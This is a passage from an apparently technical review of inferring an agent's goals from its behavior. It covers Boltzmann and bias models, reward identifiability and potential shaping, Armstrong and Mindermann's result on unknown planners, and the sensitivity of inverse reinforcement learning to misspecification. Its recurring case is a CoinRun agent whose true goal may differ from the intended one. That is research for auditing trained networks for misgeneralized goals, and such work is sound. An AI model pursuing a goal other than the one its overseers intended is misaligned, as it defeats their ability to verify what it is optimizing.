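The planning model also matched human judgment more closely. Eight people watched ten journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and guessed the agent's goal as each one progressed. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with the oracle's. In one journey, the agent turned back for a second key, which led most observers to rule out the yellow gem. The Boltzmann method kept favoring the yellow gem because it assigns a fairly high probability to agents undoing their own steps by mistake.

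People also simplify planning by relying on familiar routines. Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who sometimes drives to a well-known place near the destination and continues from there. An observer who assumed ordinary Boltzmann choice gave the driver's true reward less probability after seeing more journeys, and after five gave it less than 0.03. An observer who allowed for routines, without knowing which ones the driver had, gave it 0.55. Cundy and Filan also tested the idea on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. Modeling players as knowing how to reach certain popular pages raised the accuracy of predicting the target page from 62% to 66%.

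Later models differ in which of the agent's abilities they limit. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one Boltzmann rule for a demonstrator's choice of strategy and another for errors in carrying it out, so a badly executed demonstration can still be evidence of a sensible plan. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an agent with limited memory.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Budgets and routines describe particular ways of falling short. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to compare many kinds of error on equal terms. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation that an optimal agent repeats until its values settle:

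V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

They then changed one part at a time.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replace the maximum with an average that weights each action by exp(β × its value) |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability P to the power n and rescale, so that a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each P by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale, with ω above zero for optimism |
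| Prospect bias | Replace a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss r with −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Extremal | Replace the sum of present and future reward with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV, so that the peak matters most |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, stop after h updates, or discount the near future more steeply than the far future |

The investigator chooses a bias and its strength, solves the changed equation for each candidate reward, and uses the resulting policy as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

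Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated agents with each bias, gave the observer the correct model of the bias, and measured *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward. They had expected the rewards of optimal agents to be the easiest to infer. Instead, with 30 observed steps, every bias except the prospect bias made inference better than with an optimal agent at one or more strengths. With each bias at its best strength, optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other strengths made inference worse.

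This happens because optimal behavior is often the same under many goals. In the paper's small grid, an agent can head for a large distant reward or a smaller near one, and a hole lies on the direct path to the large one. An optimal agent goes around the hole to the large reward whether the near one is worth 1 or 0. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so its behavior reveals the near reward's value.

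They found the same in a driving simulation. A car wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven time steps ahead always merges between the cars. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead do the same unless they care a great deal about speed, in which case they leave the road to overtake. The observer's log loss was 1.383 for the seven-step driver, equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of 25%, the same as guessing at random. For the three-step driver it was 0.690, equivalent to a probability of 50%.

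Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann behavior can be informative when optimal behavior reveals nothing. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. At β = 1, that is 73% for θ = 1 and 88% for θ = 2. The proof assumes that the observer knows these probabilities exactly and also knows β, since the probabilities depend only on the product βθ. At β = 1, telling θ = 9 from θ = 10 would mean distinguishing error rates of 1.2 and 0.5 in 10,000.

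### What it costs to treat a bias as noise

The observer in those experiments knew the bias. But Chan and colleagues also had the observer assume Boltzmann choice with β = 10 whatever the agent's real bias was. The resulting loss of accuracy was much greater than the differences in accuracy between biases when the observer modeled them correctly. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its prior. The loss was also large in the driving simulation.

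For example, suppose a short-sighted agent looks only four steps ahead. A prize worth 4 is six steps away, and a prize worth 1 is two steps away. With γ = 0.9, the distant prize is worth 2.4 at the start and the near one 0.9, but the agent sees only the near one and walks to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 10 might compare the true values with the reverse, in which the near prize is worth 4 and the distant one 1. After a single walk, that observer will favor the reversed values by about 2 million to 1. An observer who knows about the four-step limit will conclude that the walk gives no evidence about which prize the agent values more, since the agent would have gone to the near prize in either case.

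Setting β = 10 probably makes the Boltzmann rule look worse than it has to. With β = 1, the same walk favors the rival by about 5 to 1, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness and the extremal bias. Chan and colleagues did not compare their models with a fitted β, so their result mostly concerns the common practice of assuming a fairly rational agent without checking.

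A rough model of an agent's bias may be enough to avoid most of the harm from ignoring it. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did an observer who mistook an agent that planned a fixed number of steps ahead for one that discounted the future too steeply, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues concede that an observer needs a precise model to get the extra information that a bias can provide. All their agents were simulated, and their list of biases came from research on people. A trained network may have quite different biases.

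### The price of a richer model

Each of these models replaces the single number β with several unknowns. Inverse plan search needs two parameters for the budget, one for the noise in the search, and a rule of thumb that guides the search. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on agents whose settings differed from the ones it assumed. In the gem maze, its accuracy ranged from 53% to 90%, compared with 73% when the settings matched. Part of that range was due to how erratic the agents were, since the goals of more efficient agents were easier to infer whatever the method assumed. One could estimate such parameters by testing the agent, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes a way to choose the test environments that reveal the most about an agent's planning limits.

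Computation also grows. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a successor to inverse plan search, gives the computation needed to simulate every possible agent as the number of goals times the planning budget times the number of time steps. With 20 goals, a budget of 100 and 50 steps, that is 100,000 units of search. Trying five values for each of two unknown parameters raises it to 2.5 million. With Cundy and Filan's routines, computation grows exponentially, because a great many combinations of routines and single steps could have produced the same observed journey.

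The most serious drawback of using a flexible model to test goals is that behavior that seems to reveal the goal can also be explained by a systematic error. Suppose the investigator allows that the agent may have a habit of always stepping right, whatever its goal, and assumes that without this habit it follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If the agent steps right ten times in test A, the habit could explain every step.

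| Prior probability of the habit | Odds for the rightward goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 44 to 1 |
| 1% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.4 to 1 |

The conclusion now depends mostly on the prior probability that the investigator gave the habit before the test. More repetitions don't help. With a prior of 1%, another ten steps right reduce the odds in favor of the rightward goal to 1.2 to 1. An agent with that goal and β = 1 would probably have stepped left by then, so an unbroken run is probably due to the habit, which is equally likely under both goals. If the investigator adds the habit only after seeing ten steps right, and only to the coin goal, almost any behavior becomes compatible with wanting the coin.

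An investigator can limit this by listing the possible biases before the test, allowing each one under every goal, and estimating how common they are from tasks where the agent's goal is known. Inferring the biases and the goal together from the agent's behavior is harder, because many combinations of the two can fit the same behavior. Changing the test can help more than improving the prior. In test B, both routes lead right, so a habit of stepping right doesn't favor either one, and an agent that wants the coin can still show it by taking the route that passes it.

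## What observed behavior cannot settle

A habit of always stepping right could hide an agent's goal in test A, and switching to test B could reveal it. But some uncertainty about goals remains even when the investigator knows what the agent would do in every situation. How much remains depends on what the investigator knows about the *planner*, the whole mapping from a goal to behavior, including the agent's biases and limits.

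### Many rewards, one policy

If the investigator knows the planner exactly, for example the Boltzmann rule with a known β and discount factor γ, behavior determines the reward except for changes that never affect a choice. Rewards that differ only by such changes can still look like very different goals.

One of them is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for every step as follows:

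R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent at a fork can go right and take a prize worth 5, which ends the game, or go left to a ledge. From the ledge it can take a coin worth 10 or drop down and get nothing, and either ends the game. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 5. Let Φ be 5 on the ledge and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
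|---|---|---|
| Fork to small prize | 5 | 5 |
| Fork to ledge | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ledge to coin | 10 | 5 |
| Ledge to ground | 0 | −5 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent likes standing on the ledge, cares half as much about the coin, and hates dropping down. But going left is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and on the ledge the coin is still worth 10 more than dropping, because the extra terms cancel along any course of action. Each step adds γΦ for the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every option the agent has there. Any rule that depends only on differences in value between options, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy rules, therefore predicts the same behavior under both rewards.

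The other adjustment is *redistribution over next states*. When an action has random results, the planner uses only the average reward, so raising the reward for one result and lowering it for another doesn't change behavior if the average stays the same. The lottery described earlier pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which averages 0.5. An agent whose reward is −4 for winning and 1 for losing also averages 0.5, so it gambles exactly as often. If a result never happens, its reward can be anything. While the end wall in CoinRun was solid, behavior could not show how much the agent valued passing through it.

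The behavior of an *optimal* agent reveals even less about its rewards. At the fork, an agent that never makes a mistake goes left whether the coin is worth 6 or 600, since any value above 5.6 makes left the better choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the general case, in which we can choose a new value for every state and then adjust the rewards freely, as long as the same actions remain optimal. Boltzmann errors remove this freedom, as in Chan and colleagues' proof.

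### What more environments can reveal

An investigator can often tell such rewards apart by watching the agent in a different situation. For example, if the lottery pays out half the time, an agent that likes winning values it at 2.5 and one that likes losing values it at −1.5. If each can choose between the lottery and a sure 2, then at β = 1 the first gambles 62% of the time and the second 3%.

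The ambiguity from potential shaping is harder to remove. Suppose the step onto the ledge becomes slippery, and half the time the agent falls into a pit, which ends the game with nothing. Going left is now worth 4.5 under both the original and the shaped reward, because the agent collects the shaping reward of 4.5 only if it reaches the ledge. Changing the layout or the odds never distinguishes the two reward functions, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

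The result changes if the investigator defines rewards by state and action only, as economists usually do. The shaped reward then gives 4.5 for stepping left, whether or not the agent reaches the ledge. On the slippery floor, the value of going left is 4.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 6.75. At β = 1, the agent goes left 38% of the time under the original reward and 85% under the shaped reward, although the two rewards were indistinguishable on the dry floor. The table lists what is needed to remove each ambiguity.

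| What behavior leaves open | What removes it |
|---|---|
| How reward is split among random results | Environments with different odds |
| The reward for events that never happen | Environments where they can happen |
| Shaping written into the reward for an action | Environments where actions have different results |
| Shaping written into the reward for reaching a state | No change of layout or odds, only a different discount factor |

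For instance, with a discount factor of 0.5, going left at the fork is worth 5 under the original reward and 7 under the shaped one. Scaling the reward up and β down by the same factor also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged in every environment.

Observing an agent in two environments may be enough to identify an action-based reward up to an added constant. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that this is possible when the environments have sufficiently different dynamics, the agent follows the causal-entropy rule, and its reward is the same in both.

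Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment that shows how a method can fail in practice when it mixes up a reward with the environment it came from. In 2018, Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots to imitate an expert, then disabled two of the legs. A method whose learned reward depended on the original body failed completely. Their own method learned the reward and the shaping term separately, and the robot used the recovered reward to learn a new way of crawling. The guarantee behind this method holds only when the result of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

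### When the planner is unknown

So far the planner has been fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the investigator can still infer if the planner is unknown too. They treat a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so an account of an agent with policy π is a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the investigator already knows π for every situation.

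Even then, any reward function fits. For any R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π. More observation cannot help, because the investigator has already observed everything.

In the CoinRun case, the agent's observed policy is to run right, dodge obstacles and continue past the coin. A sensible account might be that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end and plans competently, with some mistakes. The following accounts, named for convenience, fit the policy equally well.

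| Account | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Returns this policy for every reward |
| Greedy | 1 for each move the agent makes in fact, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each move the agent makes in fact, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Negated twin | Minus the sensible reward, so reaching the end is bad | Does what the sensible planner would do for the opposite reward |

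The indifferent agent acts without wanting anything. The greedy agent is perfectly rational and wants to make exactly these moves. The anti-greedy agent dislikes every move it makes, and always chooses what it dislikes. The negated twin wants to avoid the end of the level, but it heads there skillfully because its planner works against its own preferences.

These accounts are absurd as descriptions of motives, but some are more useful than others. On the indifferent account, the network is a collection of habits with no goal, which is a serious hypothesis about some networks. All of the accounts also predict the agent's behavior perfectly, since Armstrong and Mindermann assumed complete knowledge of the policy. The choice between them matters when someone needs the goal for another purpose, such as building an assistant to pursue it. An assistant given the negated twin's goal would work to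 prevent what the agent wants.

Hedging between possible reward functions gives the assistant limited protection. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted rewards from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. For example, if the assistant has to choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1, it can lose 2 by choosing wrongly. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better.

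### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists face the same problem with any data, since infinitely many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. One might hope the sensible account needs a shorter program than the strange ones.

Their argument has two steps. Any account that fits contains the policy, because running the planner on its reward produces π. Turning a program for the account into a program for the policy takes only a few more lines. And from the policy, each strange account is again only a few lines away. The indifferent account needs an instruction to return π for every reward, and the greedy account needs an instruction to give 1 for whatever π does, plus a short search for the largest value. Writing K for program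 length, this gives

K(strange account) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the simplest one. The constant c is the cost of the extra lines.

The inequality depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account and every other account takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a language as *c-reasonable* if the conversions never add more than c to the length, and they call a language reasonable if c is intuitively small enough. They give strong reasons to think ordinary languages qualify, since a search for the largest value is a short loop, but their results depend almost entirely on this assumption. Given a reasonable language, they prove that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts are within c of the shortest possible length. They also prove that the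 sensible account and its negated twin differ in length by at most c, since negating twice restores the original.

This does not prove that simplicity favors the strange accounts. A common prior halves an account's probability for every extra bit of length. If c were 20 bits, the inequality would still allow the sensible account to be about a million times more probable than the indifferent one, but no more than that. Simplicity penalizes the negated twin even less, because in most languages writing −10 in place of 10, and searching for the smallest value in place of the largest, adds almost no length.

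The argument that a preference for simplicity would lead the investigator astray also requires the sensible account to be much longer than the shortest account that fits the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, and judgments on that differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time. The policy contains none of this information, so including it makes the program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple procedure for extracting preferences from behavior.

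These arguments are persuasive when applied to people, but they don't carry over directly to a trained network. An agent in a platform game has far fewer motives than a person, and a reward function for reaching the right-hand end is short. However, a planner has to specify what the agent would do with every goal, including goals it never had, and the policy doesn't contain that information. It is an open question whether the sensible account of a network is nearly as short as the strange ones.

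Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that count running time as well as length, but the indifferent account stays near the minimum because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward also fails, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the first three accounts in the table, but a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others can satisfy that requirement.

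### The same problem in economics

Economists need to know people's preferences to predict behavior under conditions nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so high and varied so little that past data can't show what a tax cut would do.

Economists fix the planner in advance. They assume that the person follows the causal-entropy equations, which they derive from Gumbel shocks, and that the discount factor and the dynamics are known. They usually also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the person has correct beliefs about what each action leads to. The difference in value between two actions is then the log of the odds between them, divided by β.

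In a state with two actions, there are two rewards to find, but behavior gives only one equation, for the difference in value between the actions. However many actions a state has, behavior gives one equation too few and leaves one number undetermined, the potential Φ(s).

The usual remedy is to assume the reward for one *anchor* action in each state. In the ledge example, assuming that dropping down has a reward of 0 selects the original reward function, and assuming −5 selects the shaped one. Both fit the behavior perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which assumption is wrong. An anchor is more convincing when the setting provides a neutral action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialized fiction, in which the researchers set the value of quitting the story to zero. For a network, no action is so obviously neutral. Standing still in a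 game could be worth something to an agent that avoids monsters.

Without an anchor, a version of the greedy account remains possible even when the planner is fixed. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) fits any behavior. With β = 1, this reward gives every state a value of zero, because the exponentials of the rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, and the log of 1 is 0. The agent then takes each action with probability π(a | s), so the reward only encodes how often the agent takes each action. This reward is the true one with Φ set to the value of each state, so an investigator can arrive at it without assuming anything odd about the planner.

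Some predictions are the same whichever reward is correct. Raising the small prize from 5 to 7 shrinks the gap at the fork from 4 to 2 under both the original and the shaped reward. But if the floor is made slippery, the action-based versions give different predictions. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain classes of prediction hold even when the reward is not identified.

The analysis so far takes the distribution of the noise as given. Without that assumption, behavior reveals less about the goal. Suppose the noise in test A need only average zero, and an agent with the coin goal prefers left by 1. Let the random shock to the gap in favor of right be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The agent then steps right 90% of the time, just as an agent with the rightward goal might. Other shocks would produce any other percentage. Philip Haile, Ali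 Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok made the corresponding point about games in 2008. *Quantal response equilibrium*, a standard model of players who choose noisily and expect others to do the same, can fit any pattern of play in any game if the distribution of the noise is unrestricted. A good fit is then not evidence for the model. The Boltzmann rule avoids this problem only because it fixes the shape of the noise in advance.

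### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Rational expectations is a strong assumption for a trained network, which may have false beliefs about its environment. An agent that wants the coin would step right in test A if it believed that coins are always at the right-hand end, as every training level suggested. If we treat that belief as part of the planner, this is a case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but a much less far-fetched one than the anti-greedy account.

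Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, isolate the effect of beliefs by assuming everything else is known. The agent maximizes its expected utility, and the investigator can observe that utility. The agent also has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They call the agent *grounded* because it correctly predicts the results of each decision in its training environment. They ask what it will do after the environment changes.

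Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, two patients in five have a certain blood pressure, call it state Z. A second drug now puts every patient in state Z. The paper constructs two world models that match on everything the agent could have seen in training but differ on the patients whom the drug moved into state Z.

| Situation | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
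|---|---|---|
| Training, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| Second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model chooses treatment 1, and an agent with the second chooses treatment 0. Both want their patients to recover, behave identically in training, and make no mistakes.

Bellot and colleagues then work out when an investigator can rule out a decision. In the example, only the 40% of patients already in state Z provide evidence, and the other 60% could turn out either way. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of the 40%, so after the change its success rate lies between 40% and 100%. Treatment 0 succeeds for half of them, so its rate lies between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the investigator can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had been in state Z during training, each range would have been only 10 points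 wide, and a gap of more than 10 points between their lower ends would have ruled out the worse treatment. For changes that set a variable to a fixed value, the condition is exact. Whenever the ranges overlap, for each treatment there is a world model consistent with the training behavior that makes the agent choose it.

Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the investigator can't rule out any decision, whatever its earlier behavior. Some of the agent's beliefs also can't be inferred from behavior at all. For example, one standard definition of fairness compares a person's outcome with what it would have been had they belonged to another group. The range of beliefs about this kind of fairness that are compatible with the data always has the maximum width.

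The bounds get weaker if the investigator doesn't know the goal exactly. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement is good. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 then falls from −0.4, its value with a known goal, to −0.64. If no connection is assumed between the agent's goal and the measurement, the bound falls to −1 and gives no information.

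Economists sometimes use the same relation in reverse, inferring beliefs from known goals. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could reasonably assume that servers want to win the game. With that goal fixed, the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann uses the same idea.

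### Learning the planner from known goals

The strange accounts are harder to defend if the investigator knows the agent's goal in some tasks. The indifferent planner fails if the agent behaves differently in the same level when it has a different known goal. The anti-greedy planner and the negated twin fail if the agent usually achieves its known goal.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with twelve simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The six types of demonstrator were an optimal planner, two that discounted the future inconsistently, one that saw only nearby rewards, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type came in a version with Boltzmann noise and one without.

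The researchers modeled the planner as a neural network built to imitate the repeated Bellman update. It takes a grid and a reward function and returns action probabilities. In the *known-goal* method, they trained it on 7,000 tasks where they supplied the demonstrator's reward and policy. Then they froze the network and, on 1,000 more tasks, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched what the demonstrator did. In the *near-optimal* method, they had no known rewards, so they first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. For comparison, they trained networks to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent and kept them fixed. To score each method, they planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the available true reward this earned.

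| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn both, from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, and the known-goal method stayed above 79% for every demonstrator. The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice, since the inferred rewards were nearly worthless when nothing favored a sensible planner. Yet this method was better at predicting what the demonstrators would do. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0% for the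 known-goal method. So accurate prediction in new layouts doesn't show that the investigator has found the right goal.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their result because a neural network is a poor substitute for an exact planner. Replacing the network with exact planning equations raised the score for the optimal demonstrator from 86.9% to 98.1%. That gain is about as large as the average benefit of learning the planner instead of assuming a Boltzmann one.

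The reply depends on the investigator knowing the agent's goal in the training tasks, and on the agent planning the same way in the others. Both were true by design in these experiments, because the same random generator produced the known and unknown tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to any goal the agent hasn't yet had, because a planner could in principle behave normally for the 7,000 known rewards and strangely for the next. Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that demonstrators plan the same way in similar environments, and by penalizing complicated planners. They concede that the assumption is strong, since people have different habits in different kinds of task.

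The first condition is harder to meet for a network, as CoinRun showed. Building a known-goal agent would require varying the training levels enough to separate the coin from everything that usually accompanies it, and then checking the result. If all the known-goal tasks lead right, the second condition fails for an agent that never learned to walk left.

### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

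People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare the situation to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

One such assumption, which Shah and colleagues make in the near-optimal method, is that the agent is close to optimal. This excludes the anti-greedy account and the negated twin, because in both the agent does badly by its own rewards. It doesn't exclude the other two. The greedy agent is perfectly optimal, and so is the indifferent one, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Excluding these also requires restricting the rewards. Shah and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the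 agent's position but not on its action, which rules out a reward for making particular moves.

A test that compares a short list of goal hypotheses under one behavioral model makes both kinds of assumption. The coin goal and the rightward goal are both about places in the level, and under the Boltzmann rule with a positive β, the agent tends to do what serves its goal. Long experience of human motives supports such assumptions about people, but for a trained network they rest on analogy unless the investigator has other evidence about how the network came to act as it does.

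### Evidence beyond behavior

The training record is one source of such evidence. In CoinRun it doesn't distinguish the two goals, because both earned full reward in every training level, but an investigator can still learn a good deal from it about the planner. If the agent hardly ever had to walk left, a habit of stepping right becomes more plausible, and ten steps right are then much weaker evidence about its goal, as calculated earlier. This assumes the investigator can tell which habits a given kind of training produces. They could check by training several agents the same way and seeing how many acquire the habit.

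The network's internals are another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and two different computations could have led her to do so. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above one half. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to charm him, in which case she estimates her chances from his confident betting and calls if they are below one half.

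Reading the program would show which Alice is playing, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "probability of winning" might track something else. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for. The problem is harder in a brain or a neural network, where the variables have no names.

For the coin agent, an investigator could look for the part of the network that represents the coin's position, alter it, and see whether the agent changes direction. A change would be evidence that the coin matters to the agent's choices, even in levels where its behavior fits both goals. This inference assumes that the altered part represents the coin and not, for example, the wall that stood beside it in training. Even if that assumption is correct, the investigator would still have to judge whether the coin's influence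 reflects a goal or a habit.

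## How far the inferred goal goes wrong when the model is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an investigator who knows nothing about the planner. Most investigators have a model that is roughly right, such as the Boltzmann rule, and need to know whether the goal they infer with it will also be roughly right. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice can be worse than ignoring the behavior. Two groups have since studied mathematically how error in the model affects the inferred goal, and their results seem at first to disagree.

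### What counts as getting the goal right

Skalse and Abate set up the problem with two behavioral models. The agent has a true reward R* and follows a rule g, so the investigator observes the behavior g(R*). The investigator assumes a different rule f and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward R_H that predicts exactly this behavior:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g if R_H is in the same *equivalence class* as R* for every R*. Under the weaker of their two definitions, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger, if they rank all policies in the same order.

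Suppose an agent has three options worth 3, 2 and 0. An inferred reward of 3, 0 and 2 has the same optimal policy but ranks the options differently. An inferred reward of 3, 1 and 0 ranks the options correctly but still ranks some policies wrongly. For example, choosing between the best and worst options with equal probability is worth 1.5 under both this reward and the true one, which is less than the middle option's true value of 2 but more than its inferred value of 1. Getting the optimal policy right is enough if someone will optimize the inferred reward perfectly, but ranking all policies correctly matters if they will use it to compare imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number.

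A lemma then identifies every wrong model that f can tolerate. Suppose f recovers the right class when it is correct. Then f is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the real agent has to behave as the assumed model would with an equivalent goal. A wrong β meets this condition, because it has the same effect as rescaling the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

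### Which wrong models do no harm

| Assumed model | Real models that still give the right optimal policies | Real models that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Boltzmann with a different β |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | Causal entropy with a different weight on entropy |

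The optimality row follows from the lemma. If two rewards have the same optimal policies, an optimal agent behaves the same under both, so no transformation t produces a model different from f. Even when the agent is optimal, its behavior doesn't reveal how it ranks the other policies.

The Boltzmann model can be much less accurate and still meet the weaker standard. Suppose an agent with the coin goal really follows the 10% slip rule, but the investigator assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. The investigator then infers a gap of 2.2 in favor of the coin in both test A and test B, where the true gaps are 1 and 4. The inferred goal has the right optimal policy, but under that goal, losing the coin for good is no worse than a false step the agent can correct.

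The Boltzmann assumption is unreliable when the agent follows the causal entropy model, because an entropy-seeking agent can prefer a worse action. In the four-door example, the agent went right 55% of the time although the best prize was on the left. An investigator who assumed Boltzmann choice would conclude that going right was better by 0.2, when it was worse by 1.

### A wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics

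Unlike a wrong β, a wrong discount factor can reverse the agent's apparent preference. Suppose an agent can take a prize worth 4 now or a prize worth 10 after ten steps. Its true discount factor is 0.9, so the later prize is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.5, now, and at β = 1 the agent takes the immediate prize 63% of the time. The investigator knows that the immediate prize is worth 4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. From the same choices, the investigator infers that the later prize is worth only 3.5/0.99¹⁰, or 3.9, and so concludes that the agent slightly prefers the immediate prize. In fact, the agent values the later one two and a half times as much. An assistant acting on this conclusion would give the agent the prize it values less if both were available at once. Any assumed discount factor above about 0.986 causes the reversal.

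Skalse and Abate prove that no model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, even under the weaker standard. This result covers the optimal, Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect what happens next. They found this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to work out which one an agent used.

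The same holds for the dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which the floor may be slippery, so that an agent trying to go right moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each result. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the two rewards produce the same behavior on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, the agent with the first reward goes right and the agent with the second goes left. An investigator who is wrong about the floor can therefore infer the opposite preference.

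### How large the error can get

The equivalence classes don't separate small errors from disastrous ones. The 2023 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tested that idea by measuring the distance between rewards. To remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, the measure replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, then scales that to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between the resulting vectors.

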